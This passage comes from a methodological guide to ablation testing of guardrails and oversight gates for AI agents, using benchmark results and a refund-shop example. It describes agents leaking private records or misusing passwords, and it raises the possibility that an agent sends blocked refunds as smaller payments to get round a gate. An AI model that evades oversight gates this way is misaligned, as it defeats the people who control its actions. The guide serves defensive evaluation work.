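| Harmless-task score, MAS-Guard | 48.4% | 50.2% | 58.4% |

The overall benefit looks almost the same for GPT-5.6-Terra and Grok-4.3, but it comes from different attacks. Without a guardrail, OverThink succeeded against GPT-5.6-Terra in 34.5% of cases and never against Grok-4.3, so the layer had nothing to prevent for Grok-4.3. On the other five benchmarks, Grok-4.3 was much more vulnerable and gained about twice as much from the layer. On OmniLeak, which tests whether agents expose private database records, MAS-Guard reduced Grok-4.3's exposure score from 16.3% to 0.1%. The other two models scored 0.1% without a guardrail, so a test of only those two would have shown almost no benefit.

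The effect of Delimiter, another defence in the comparison, varied even more between models. Delimiter marks outside text as untrusted and tells the agent to treat it as data. It reduced attack success from 27.1% to 9.0% with GPT-5.6-Terra and from 30.6% to 10.4% with Muse-Glimmer-30B, but only from 30.9% to 26.2% with Grok-4.3. This variation makes sense because the defence relies on the agent to follow an instruction.

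The small losses on harmless tasks are encouraging, though the researchers' standard for an acceptable loss is weak. They accepted a score if it was no lower than the bottom of the unguarded agent's 95% interval. A smaller test has a wider interval, so the same standard would allow a larger loss. Setting the largest acceptable loss before the test avoids this problem.

The attack results may also be better than a new user would get. Kachuee and colleagues had an AI system write the layer's policies from each benchmark's documentation and some sample cases kept separate from the test cases. For AgentLeak, a privacy benchmark, the policy for each case listed exactly what information the agent could and couldn't share, which is more precise than the rules most companies have.

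### When a result expires

An ablation result applies to a particular model, prompt, set of tools and policy. If one of these changes, a safeguard that looked redundant may become necessary.

*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) tested this with an agent whose notes contained passwords, some of which belonged to other people. The agent had four written safeguards against using the wrong one, such as a requirement to check that a password belonged to the person making the request. These were instructions to the model rather than gates outside it, but they overlapped in the same way. Liu and Long measured misuse under all 16 combinations of the safeguards.

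With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent, either of two safeguards was enough by itself. Deletions that left the agent adequately protected caused new misuse in about 1.6% of runs, compared with 42.2% for deletions that didn't. So and colleagues then let a program propose deletions and kept any that passed an acceptance test. In one case, the test required better task scores and no new misuse, and three deletions in a row passed. The resulting agent misused passwords in 2.5% of runs with DeepSeek, but in 57.5% with Qwen3-30B, a weaker model. Two stronger models stayed at or below 5%. No single safeguard was enough for Qwen3-30B, so the deleted ones may have made a difference there.

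A system's *margin*, as So and colleagues define it, is the smallest number of further removals that would raise harm above 5%. Here it fell from two to one, although misuse hardly changed. Before removing a gate permanently, a tester can check the margin by ablating the gates that would remain. In the two-gate example, the tester would run the agent without A, then without both A and B. The second run would show that B was the last protection.

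Cartagena and Teixeira found in the GAP benchmark that the prompt can matter as much as the model. A policy change can also change what the results mean. If the shop raises its refund limit from $100 to $300, an unapproved $240 refund is no longer unsafe, and the old stress tasks no longer test the rule.

The shop should therefore state the conditions under which its result holds, and repeat at least a short stress test when one of them changes, including when it changes another gate. For example, if the shop removes its fraud classifier, last month's finding that the approval rule adds only five refunds no longer applies.

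### Reading the pattern of results

Decision accuracy, activations and live effects are easier to interpret together than separately.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Good decisions on prepared cases, no activations, no live effect | The live tasks did not test the layer | Run tasks that make it intervene |
| Good decisions, many activations, no live effect | Masking, a bypass, or blocks that do not matter | Trace what happened to each blocked action |
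| Large live effect, many false alarms | The layer may be blocking indiscriminately | Compare it with a sham gate |
| Effect on stress tasks, none on routine tasks | The layer works like insurance | Estimate how often the stress occurs in real use |

Suppose the shop's gate stops 40 refunds on a stress suite, but the number of wrongful refunds is the same in both arms. The tester can check the test ledger to see what happened to the refunds flagged in the observe-only arm. If the payments failed anyway, another safeguard was masking the gate's effect. If they went through and were wrongful, the tester should check whether the same money left by another route in the on arm, such as three smaller payments. If they went through and the customers were entitled to the money, the gate was stopping harmless refunds.

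When a guardrail has a large effect but also raises many false alarms, as RoboSafe did in the household-robot study, the effect may come from blocking almost everything. A sham gate can test for that.

The shop can calculate how common attacks must be for a layer that works like insurance to pay for itself. Suppose the approval rule prevents $9,000 of losses on a suite of 200 attempted frauds, or $45 per attempt. If handling approvals costs $60 for every 200 ordinary conversations, the rule breaks even when about 1.3 in 200 conversations, or 0.7%, are attempted frauds. Below that rate the shop loses money on average, though it may still want protection against a rare but very large loss. This assumes that real frauds resemble the ones in the suite.

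### The minimum report

A report should begin by stating exactly what was switched off, because removing a component can change how the rest of the layer behaves. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş demonstrated this with BARBICAN, a gateway their group developed to screen tool calls. Its early stages settle the clear cases and send borderline ones to a classifier. They tested it on 25,000 prompts, switching the classifier off in several ways. Between 12 and 674 decisions changed, depending on what the gateway did with the borderline cases. Only one of the 19 layered defences they reviewed came with a clear account of what happened to such cases.

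They also recommend *constant substitution*, in which the tester leaves the component in place but fixes its verdict, first at "harmless" and then at "malicious". In BARBICAN, a fixed verdict of "harmless" could release only 152 inputs, all of them attacks. In normal operation, the classifier had judged 1,342 borderline inputs harmless, but the gateway blocked 1,330 of them. Replacing the classifier with a much stronger one therefore made little difference. The shop could run the same test on its fraud classifier. If neither fixed verdict changes any payments, the classifier has no influence on that suite, however accurate it is.

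The report should also include every outcome the tester measured. *SecureGARD* (2026) describes an oversight layer with a component that helps an agent recover when a necessary step is missing. Without that component, task success fell by 8.3 points in ordinary runs and 9.8 points under attack, while the attack success rate stayed the same. Reporting only the attack success rate would have made the component look useless.

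Unreported ablations matter too, because a team that runs enough ablations will probably find a significant effect by chance. A good example comes from So and colleagues, who recorded 177 predictions and reported what happened to all of them: 113 held, 49 failed, nine held in part and six could not be scored.

For the shop, a minimum report might look like this:

| Item | What the shop reports |
|---|---|
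| What was off | The $100 rule and approval queue were off, so large refunds went straight to payment. The prompt, fraud classifier and log were unchanged. |
| Suites | 200 stress tasks written from the refund policy and past frauds, and 1,000 routine tasks drawn at random from last month's conversations. |
| Activations | 52 of 200 stress runs and 15 of 1,000 routine runs. |
| Unsafe refunds | On stress tasks, 45 of 200 runs with the layer off and 34 of 200 with it on. The difference is 5.5 points (95% interval: 1 to 10). On routine tasks, none in either arm. |
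| Cost to ordinary work | Task success was 0.5 points lower with the layer on (90% interval: 1.7 lower to 0.7 higher). Twelve of the 15 routine activations stopped acceptable refunds. |
| Models and prompts | One model and one system prompt, with exact versions and test dates. |
| Other ablations | One run with the fraud classifier off and one with both gates off, with full results in an appendix. |

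The intervals should account for repeated runs and related tasks. The row on other ablations is particularly useful because the run with both gates off would show whether either gate masks the effect of the other.

### Rewriting two overclaims

Suppose the shop's first draft states: "Removing governance changed nothing, so it is free." This could mean that the layer costs nothing to keep or that the shop loses nothing by removing it. A test on 200 routine tasks with only three activations supports neither reading. A better version would be:

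> The agent completed 181 of 200 routine tasks both with the oversight layer on and with it off (the 95% interval for the difference is about 3 percentage points either way). The layer activated in three tasks and each time delayed an acceptable refund, by an average of four minutes. The agent attempted no unsafe refunds, so this test does not measure how much harm the layer prevents.

Another draft, about an agent that edits its own procedures, states: "All six unsafe edits were stopped." The count may be correct, but readers will probably take it to mean that the gate stops all unsafe edits. If the six edits came from unrelated faults, the evidence supports this:

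> The gate stopped all six unsafe edits we prepared. Its catch rate for similar edits could be from 54% to 100% (exact 95% interval). We gave the edits directly to the gate, so we did not test whether an agent would find another way to make them. We also did not measure how many acceptable edits the gate stops.

If all six edits were versions of the same repair, the report should instead state that the gate stopped one kind of unsafe edit in six attempts, and leave out the interval.
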